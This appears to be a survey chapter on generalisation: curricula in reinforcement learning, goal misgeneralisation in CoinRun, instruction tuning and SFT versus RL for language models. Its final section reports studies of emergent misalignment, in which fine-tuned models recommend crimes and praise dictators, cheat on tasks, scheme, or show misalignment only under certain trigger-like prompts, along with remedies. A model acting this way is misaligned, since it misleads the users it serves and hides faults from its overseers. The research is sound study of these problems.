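Much recent work tries to improve these estimates. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that the usual estimates miss challenging levels, and that this problem grows with the size of the environment. They report that their estimate works better, especially in large environments when they combine it with a generator that gets more frequent feedback. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) add the agent's error in predicting what happens next to the estimate, and report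 better results on unseen levels than strong earlier methods.

Another option is to replace regret with learnability, which favours levels the agent solves some of the time. A simple score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. This is highest at 50% and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) keeps the general approach but generates the task together with the level, so what the agent has to do also varies.

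### Adapting to new rules in XLand

DeepMind created a much wider variety of tasks in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the original version, in which each task combines a game, a physical layout and sometimes other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added rules about how objects interact, which brought the number of possible tasks to over $10^{40}$. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other.

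Some rules are hidden, so the agent, called AdA, has to discover them by experiment. It might need to make a certain object, but combining the wrong pair of materials could destroy them. AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, so it can use what it learned from a failed attempt.

As with the Rubik's Cube hand, this is meta-learning in which only the memory changes during the test. Agents that used a standard recurrent network as memory failed to adapt, while those that used a transformer, which can look back at many earlier moments, did best.

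Most random tasks were too easy or too hard for AdA to learn anything from, so the team tried two ways of choosing tasks automatically. The first used a task only if AdA's score and the score of an agent that did nothing met certain conditions. The second was a version of PLR that kept the tasks with the highest estimated regret. It estimated regret only on the last trial, because a task on which AdA fails at first and then succeeds does not need more practice. Both methods strongly improved AdA's performance and reduced the experience it needed.

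After training, AdA solved new tasks that people had written by hand, often within a few minutes of play. In the team's comparison, it adapted about as quickly as human players who had practised in XLand. AdA had to work out rules it had not seen, which is a much bigger change than a new arrangement of walls. However, the new tasks used the same world and basic system of objects and rules as the training tasks. The results are therefore evidence that AdA can adapt within an enormous family of tasks, much as Lake and Baroni's network could interpret new languages of a familiar type.

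### The right skills and the wrong goal

All these experiments measure whether an agent succeeds. An agent that fails may have lost its skills, or it may be using them for something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied the second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent still acts competently in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

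They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues had needed to close the performance gap between old and new levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals. Similarly, nothing in the stars-and-moons classifier's training distinguished location from shape.

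An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it quite often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent collected 59.1% of the moved coins. A baseline agent, used to estimate how many coins an agent would collect in passing, collected the coin in 55.5% of its attempts.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far. Yet the part of the network that predicts future rewards gave its highest values just in front of the wall. This part had learned to use the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right.

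In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time. The intended goal could have been either "yellow things" or "lines", because both were consistent with the training levels.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues instead spread the coins evenly over the last 20% of every level. Their agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one.

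A little variation between training levels is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

### Minimax regret as a remedy

In these experiments the researchers knew which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether a generator that searches for high-regret levels could find the informative ones by itself.

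Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of training levels. Training could end with a mouse that always runs to the corner, because this policy's average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible. A generator that maximises regret would choose the rare levels, where the same policy's return might be a full 1.0 below the best possible.

If an agent can see the whole level and its largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return is provably within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable on any mixture of the available levels. With the whole level visible, an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere, so the trained agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level. Group DRO has a similar guarantee for mixtures of known groups.

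The team tested this in three maze games. In each, an agent pursuing a substitute goal would usually behave the same way as one pursuing the intended goal. The team varied the share of training levels in which the two goals conflicted, then tested the agents on levels where the goals nearly always conflicted.

| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share of conflicting levels needed with random training |
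|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

PLR and ACCEL usually needed fewer conflicting levels than random training to learn the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, both learned it when 1% of training levels were conflicting, whereas random training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact highest possible return for each level, which they could calculate in these simple games. It was then robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was conflicting.

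With the ordinary estimate of regret, however, ACCEL did worse than random training in Keys and Chests. The conflicting levels had ten keys but only three chests, so an agent rarely got a high return there by luck. The highest recorded return was therefore too low, which made the estimate understate these levels' importance. Newer estimates of regret are meant to correct this weakness, but the studies that introduced them measured general performance, so it is still unclear whether they also prevent goal misgeneralisation.

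When no training level contained a conflict, PLR could not help, because it only replays levels that the random generator has produced. ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could create a conflict, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Engineers therefore have to let the cheese's position vary, but they don't have to know in advance that it matters. The reward must also be correct in the unusual levels. If the mouse still earned reward for reaching the corner in those levels, a search for high regret would reinforce the wrong goal.

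## Does training a language model on many tasks help with new kinds of task?

Fine-tuning a large language model on dozens of tasks phrased as instructions makes it better at types of task it was not fine-tuned on. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves performance in some other fields, though which ones varies between studies. Reinforcement learning loses much of its reputed advantage in generalisation over imitating good answers when those answers are plentiful and varied.

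### Three kinds of training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen examples of good responses to prompts. It uses the same loss, computed only on the response tokens.

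In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own responses and a program checks them, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known one. Training maximises the expected reward over the training prompts $D$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]$$

One common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

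Each of these objectives is an average over the training text or prompts, as in empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and none refers to unseen tasks. Meta-learning methods such as MLDG at least hold out some domains at every step. Engineers who want a language model to handle new tasks mostly keep the same loss and train on more varied data.

### Instruction tuning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) explicitly aimed for a model that would do well on tasks it had not been trained on. They fine-tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion weights on 62 existing datasets, writing ten differently worded instruction templates for each dataset. They called the resulting model FLAN.

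To test FLAN on new kinds of task, its developers sorted the datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and sentiment analysis. For each cluster they tested, they fine-tuned a separate model without that cluster's datasets. They also left out closely related tasks. For example, when they tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another, they left the datasets on recognising paraphrases out of the fine-tuning.

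With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN scored higher than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 20 of 25 datasets. That comparison used the best instruction wording for each dataset, and the two models had different pretraining. In a fairer comparison, between FLAN and its own pretrained model, instruction tuning improved results on most datasets, but on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. Those tasks involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining.

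Fine-tuning on more types of task improved performance on new types. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and added the others to the fine-tuning one by one, up to seven. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis and had not levelled off by the seventh. The gain also depended on instructions, since models fine-tuned on the same data without them did much worse.

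Instruction tuning made models with 68 and 137 billion weights better at held-out tasks, but it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may use up a small model's capacity.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, found otherwise. They trained T0, a model with 11 billion weights, and held out four types of task at once. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, and even a version with 3 billion weights benefited from the training. They suggest that their results may differ because their model had first learned to fill in missing words and because their prompts were more varied. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that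 extra prompts made almost no difference.

Pretraining data may include examples of a task that was held out from fine-tuning, just as CLIP's training data included many drawings. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is direct training for a question-answering test. Both teams checked for overlap between the pretraining text and the tests and found no substantial problem, but the pretraining text could still have contained similar examples.

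### Changing the rules of a game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the kind of fine-tuning matters as well as the range of tasks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on two tasks, then changed the rules and stated the new ones in the prompt.

In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version. SFT and RL started from the same briefly fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation.

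| Task under the new rules | Start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

*Share of card games solved, and share of single navigation steps that were right.*

RL also generalised better to new images. Training with RL on routes in New York raised the success rate on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while training with SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

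The gains on the card game were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gains also depended on a program that checked each answer and let the model try again. RL improved performance on the text version by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round. Practice at correcting mistakes may therefore explain much of the gain.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needed some supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Without it, the model's rambling responses earned no useful rewards and every run failed. RL also failed after too much SFT.

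### Was imitation given a fair chance?

The models trained with SFT may have failed because their instructions never changed during training. If a jack is worth 10 in every training example, a model that always counts it as 10 gets the same loss as one that uses the value stated in the prompt. Similarly, the stars-and-moons classifier could fit its training data using either location or shape.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A Qwen model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" solved 98% of the original puzzles, but none when the prompt required the numbers 1 to 4 instead. When the researchers kept the new prompt but accepted only the old words, the model solved 93%, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was not following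 the instruction to use numbers.

One change to the examples replaced the four words with random ones, which were explained in each prompt. The other added worked reasoning before each answer.

| Training | Original puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
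| SFT, both changes | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Training on varied instructions helped the model handle new instructions but not harder puzzles, much as randomising one property of a simulator does not prepare a robot for changes in another. SFT with both changes beat RL on nearly every test, but with a Llama model on five-card games, RL scored 37% and SFT 23%. Lin and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on tests that included the changed ones. This is a form of oracle selection, so all these scores are probably somewhat too high.

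The amount of SFT also matters. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked the Llama model's accuracy on the card game during SFT. Accuracy under the new rules peaked early and then fell, while accuracy under the training rules kept rising. RL recovered some of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. It worked only from checkpoints that were right about 40% to 80% of the time under the training rules. Outside that range, rewards were too one-sided to guide learning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) similarly reports that RL restored up to 99% of the lost performance in a Qwen model and 85% in a Llama model, unless SFT had gone on too long.

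Jin and colleagues think RL helps partly because many problems have several right answers. If the task is to make 24 from the cards 4, 5, 7 and 10, the example response might be $(7-5)\times10+4$. SFT penalises the model for writing $4+10\times(7-5)$ instead, but RL rewards both.

Stopping SFT at its early peak would avoid this repair, but an engineer cannot tell from accuracy and loss under the training rules when the peak occurs. They would need test problems with changed rules, and would have to guess which changes to include.

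Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, including science and planning. RL raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct response per problem improved maths about as much but improved the other tasks less.

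However, RL had used eight responses per problem. When Hou and colleagues used SFT on as many correct responses as RL had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched RL on the other tasks. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses, to match RL's total, closed the gap. The incorrect responses may have helped because they contained some correct steps. SFT did slightly better than RL when 90% of the responses came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues think larger datasets helped because they included more of the rarer solution methods.

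Some of these gains probably reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and one of the SFT models 1.1%. Random guessing would score at least about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the scoring program often could not find an answer in the response. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about three of the ten points that RL added to the twelve-task average.

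Lin et al. and Hou et al. both took their most useful responses from models already trained with RL. Their results are good evidence that SFT can transfer what a model learned through RL, but not that RL was unnecessary.

### Longer training on worked reasoning

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, the models had improved a great deal at maths and much less in other fields. Over eight passes, their performance in several other fields first fell and then rose above its starting level.

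| Fine-tuning data for Qwen3-14B | Maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same, with only the final explanations | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Maths with lower-quality solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |

*Scores on MATH500, LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond.*

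Training on the arithmetic game improved the model's performance on code and science, though the game contains neither. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models gained little from the same data, and some got worse. They wrote longer responses without becoming more accurate, as if they had copied only the style of the reasoning. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

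These results seem to conflict with those of Jin and colleagues, who also tried SFT on maths reasoning followed by RL. In their experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's average on six benchmarks outside maths fell from 55.3 at its best checkpoint to 51.1 at the end of SFT, and RL raised it to 54.6. They picked the best checkpoint using these same benchmarks, which exaggerates the fall. Their models were also smaller and older than Qwen3-14B, and Ren and colleagues found that the benefit depends on a strong starting model.

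*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, also attributes the gap in generalisation to the training data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it.

### From mathematics to other fields

Studies of RL have found that maths improves easily, even with training on other fields. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on one of four fields at a time, and training on any of them raised the model's maths score. Science improved somewhat after training on other fields, but logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on their own data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar division among six fields. Maths, code and science gained from training on other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed training on their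 own data.

That study's explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about maths, code and science, and RL draws out that knowledge. The study cites evidence that even meaningless rewards can improve maths scores. If the explanation is right, a higher maths score after training on puzzles may have little to do with what the model learned from them.

Beyond maths, the findings conflict. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that gains transfer between maths and code, but not from either to tasks that depend on knowledge. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), RL on maths raised the average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but made coding performance worse. These studies used different models and tests, so whether maths helps code may depend on the combination of model and test.

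Answer format complicates this evidence too. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find mathematical counterexamples that a program could check. Accuracy on a standard maths test, MATH-500, rose from 13% to 55% after SFT and to 65% after RL. The original model scored low largely because it did not give its answers in the required format, and SFT taught it to do so. The ten-point gain from RL is therefore better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from SFT.

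When training transfers only narrowly, an obvious fix is to train on more varied problems. In the six-field study, training on an even mixture of all six fields improved general reasoning, with little sign that the fields interfered with one another. But because the model was trained on all six, its good results on them do not show that it would improve on a seventh.

*REASONING GYM* (2025) provides programs that generate many types of reasoning problem and check the answers. Reinforcement learning on some types of problem improved performance on others in the same category, by 11.7 points in algebra and 6.3 in arithmetic. This shows transfer to new tasks, but only to ones closely related to the training tasks.

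### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a current test of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar environments. Its turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the environments. The challenge is to learn during the test, as AdA had to in XLand.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it using the Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects.

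Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With this harness and maximum reasoning effort, it also needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the weights were the same with both harnesses. The 37-point difference therefore did not come from a different training objective.

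Astra's success is strong evidence that a language model can learn the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

We cannot tell from the score which part of the training made this possible. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. To credit any one of these, we would need to compare versions of the model that differed only in that part, using the same harness. We would also need to know whether the training data included similar games, because practice on thousands of them would make the test games much less unfamiliar.

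## Can training decide which behaviour a language model carries into new situations?

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of behaviour can change how it behaves in many unrelated situations. Developers can partly control what spreads by rewarding the behaviour they want, describing the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, or blocking part of the network's internal activity during training. All three methods have worked in tests. But the evidence for rewarding wanted behaviour comes from a single company, describing the unwanted behaviour can leave a model that still shows it when given certain prompts, and blocking internal activity can remove behaviour that the developer wanted to keep.

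### Several lessons in the same examples

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered other requests in Spanish and capitals. The training data did not require this, because each habit could apply everywhere or only to maths, and all four combinations fit the examples equally well. A developer might want only the capitals to carry over.

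The same ambiguity led the CoinRun agent to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. With language models, it can be much harder to tell from the training examples which behaviour will carry over to new situations.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. They counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

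They also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests the model had picked up the apparent intent behind the code. However, the educational framing did not reduce misalignment in Nadaf's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B. Training on insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while the educational version led to 4.5% to 8.0%.

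*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, unlike a model that someone has tricked into ignoring its safety training.

Insecure code is one of several causes of the problem. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, car maintenance and maths. Every set caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini when a grader rewarded incorrect answers, even though the model received only a score and had no bad answers to imitate.

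The rate of misaligned answers depends on the model and the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on about 5,400 examples from each of four fields. Another language model scored their answers to general questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

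| Fine-tuning data | 7B, correct answers | 7B, flawed answers | 32B, flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Legal advice | 0.3% | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| Medical advice | 0.0% | 19.8% | 35.4% |
| Security advice | 0.1% | 26.3% | 40.8% |

*Misaligned answers to general questions, from one training run each. The 7B model scored 0.1% before fine-tuning.*

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which uses a different scoring scale, reports misalignment rates above 40% for OLMo 3 7B after training on wrong advice. But mixing ordinary conversations into the training data can weaken the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where the data included such conversations, only one of six fine-tuned models was clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

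One explanation is that fine-tuning leads the model to imitate, in every situation, the kind of character who would give such answers. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features. They associated one feature with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

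Models may also learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one topic. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that the general kind takes smaller changes to the weights. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules on one dataset. No strong run kept the model better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

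### Rewarding good behaviour

If bad behaviour in one field can spread, perhaps good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in twelve fields, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing. One conversation might call for correcting an unsupported medical claim, and another for introducing a risky firmware update in stages. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the response.

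These conversations made up 5% of the data for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the other 95%. A baseline model was trained on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained with the added conversations had a trait score of 0.607, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

The team then ran 53 evaluations not built from this dataset, covering deception, cheating on tasks, health advice and other subjects. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

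Two further runs left whole fields out of the trait conversations. The first excluded health and science, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations. The second used only health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. It scored 0.400 on impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. Its gain of 3.7 points on a general test of misalignment was not significant.

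In another control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not significantly improve on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved on seven. Because the prompts were identical, this is the best evidence that the reward determined what carried over.

### How far did the good behaviour travel?

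The evaluations differed from the training conversations in subject and format, but often tested similar behaviour. For example, one of the fifteen traits was pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules, which is close to not cheating on a coding task. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of deception and their truthfulness trait may depend on the same underlying tendency, and they hypothesise that many kinds of good behaviour share such tendencies. Leaving out a field tests whether a trait carries over to a new subject, but testing whether training one trait also produces others would require leaving out a trait, for example by training without honesty and then testing for deception.

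The gains were smaller on the 16 evaluations with prompts from real use, averaging 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model still improved on 14 of the 16, so the training did more than teach it to recognise artificial tests.

Some of the improvement may also come from the model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where both models answered. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the twenty measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other thirteen was only about 0.06. The gain on the scheming test was 0.002. In a related measurement, the overall rate of scheming had fallen from 68.0%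 to 39.4%, but refusals could explain much of that fall.

The team also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, to see whether the good behaviour would survive.

| Evaluation | Fall in score, model without this reinforcement learning | Fall in score, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
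| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at health advice, but the damage spread less in the trait-trained one. The traits may not be the reason, because the other model had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage, and Jagadeesh and colleagues note that a long run of standard reinforcement learning might have the same effect. Their test with harmful prompts used the proper baseline. A prompt asking the model to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336.

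Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet, and many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* adds that nobody has directly compared this approach with Anthropic's, which trains models on a written set of values and the reasons behind them.

### Naming the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting leaves the training answers unchanged and adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers in capital letters, aiming to teach it the capitals but not the Spanish. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the test. The model then answered almost entirely in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish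 without capitals.

The method works through the size of the training signal. Suppose the model's choice between English and Spanish depends on a single number, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to Spanish. Under cross-entropy, a Spanish training answer pushes that number up with a strength of

$$1-p$$

Without the instruction, $p$ might be 0.01, so the push is 0.99. With the instruction, Spanish is already likely, so $p$ might be 0.90 and the push only 0.10. The instruction does not mention capitals, so the model still has to learn those from the examples. Under a neutral prompt, the probability of capitalised English answers rose quickly during training, while that of ordinary Spanish answers soon levelled off.

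In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this account. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training worked better as inoculations. Developers can therefore compare candidate instructions without training a model on each.

The same approach reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause it: insecure code, cheating on tasks and, surprisingly, unusual tastes in art and music. Misaligned answers became rare in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An instruction that mentioned writing code but not flaws had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the security-course version of Betley and colleagues' data worked for the same reason, since it gave the model an innocent explanation for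 the flawed code.

Kaczér and colleagues found that the benefit of inoculation depended on the model. When the training data was bad legal advice, inoculation lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 25.3% to 16.5% in the 7B model and from 40.8% to 4.5% in the 32B model. The 32B model also learned less from the examples, with bad answers to legal questions falling from 31.3% to 14.9%. This is a drawback because the bad advice represents whatever a developer wants to teach.

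### When the unwanted trait comes back

An inoculated model was trained on examples that always included the instruction, so it may still show the unwanted trait when a prompt resembles that instruction. Tan and colleagues could still bring out misalignment with a short prompt about the security of the model's code. Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated GPT-4.1 models could seem well aligned in standard tests and then give misaligned answers under a harmless prompt.

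Several later papers describe which prompts bring the trait back:

- *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to do so if it produces internal activations like those produced by the inoculation instruction. This predicted the effect better than comparing the wording of the prompts.
- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that, in its harmful-advice experiments, the trait leaked most under prompts with the same structure as the instruction, even though they did not ask for the trait.
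- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as part of the instruction. Synonyms for the word, or a prompt that negated the instruction, often still triggered misalignment, though the strength varied greatly between runs.

A developer can train the model again to answer the same way with and without the inoculation instruction, as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does. This addresses a known trigger, but the examples above suggest there may be many others.

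Other remedies have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, after which they measured no misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can remain and appear only under certain prompts, both after this kind of repair and when harmless examples are mixed into the original training. Low rates of misalignment in standard tests therefore do not prove that a remedy has removed it.

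### Removing a direction from the activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, acts on the network's activations instead of its prompts. Researchers first look for a direction in the activations that represents the unwanted concept. During training, they remove that direction from every activation $h$:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1. If $h=(2,1)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, then $h\cdot v=2$ and $h'=(0.8,-0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. Later layers receive only $h'$. Making the unwanted concept stronger in $h$ therefore cannot reduce the loss, so the training examples don't push the network to strengthen it.

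Nadaf tested the same operation on Qwen2.5-14B, using several directions at once. To find them, Nadaf gave the original model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because only the description changed, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields.

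Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, measured across 2,100 answers from three runs. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that these directions cause the misalignment in this model.

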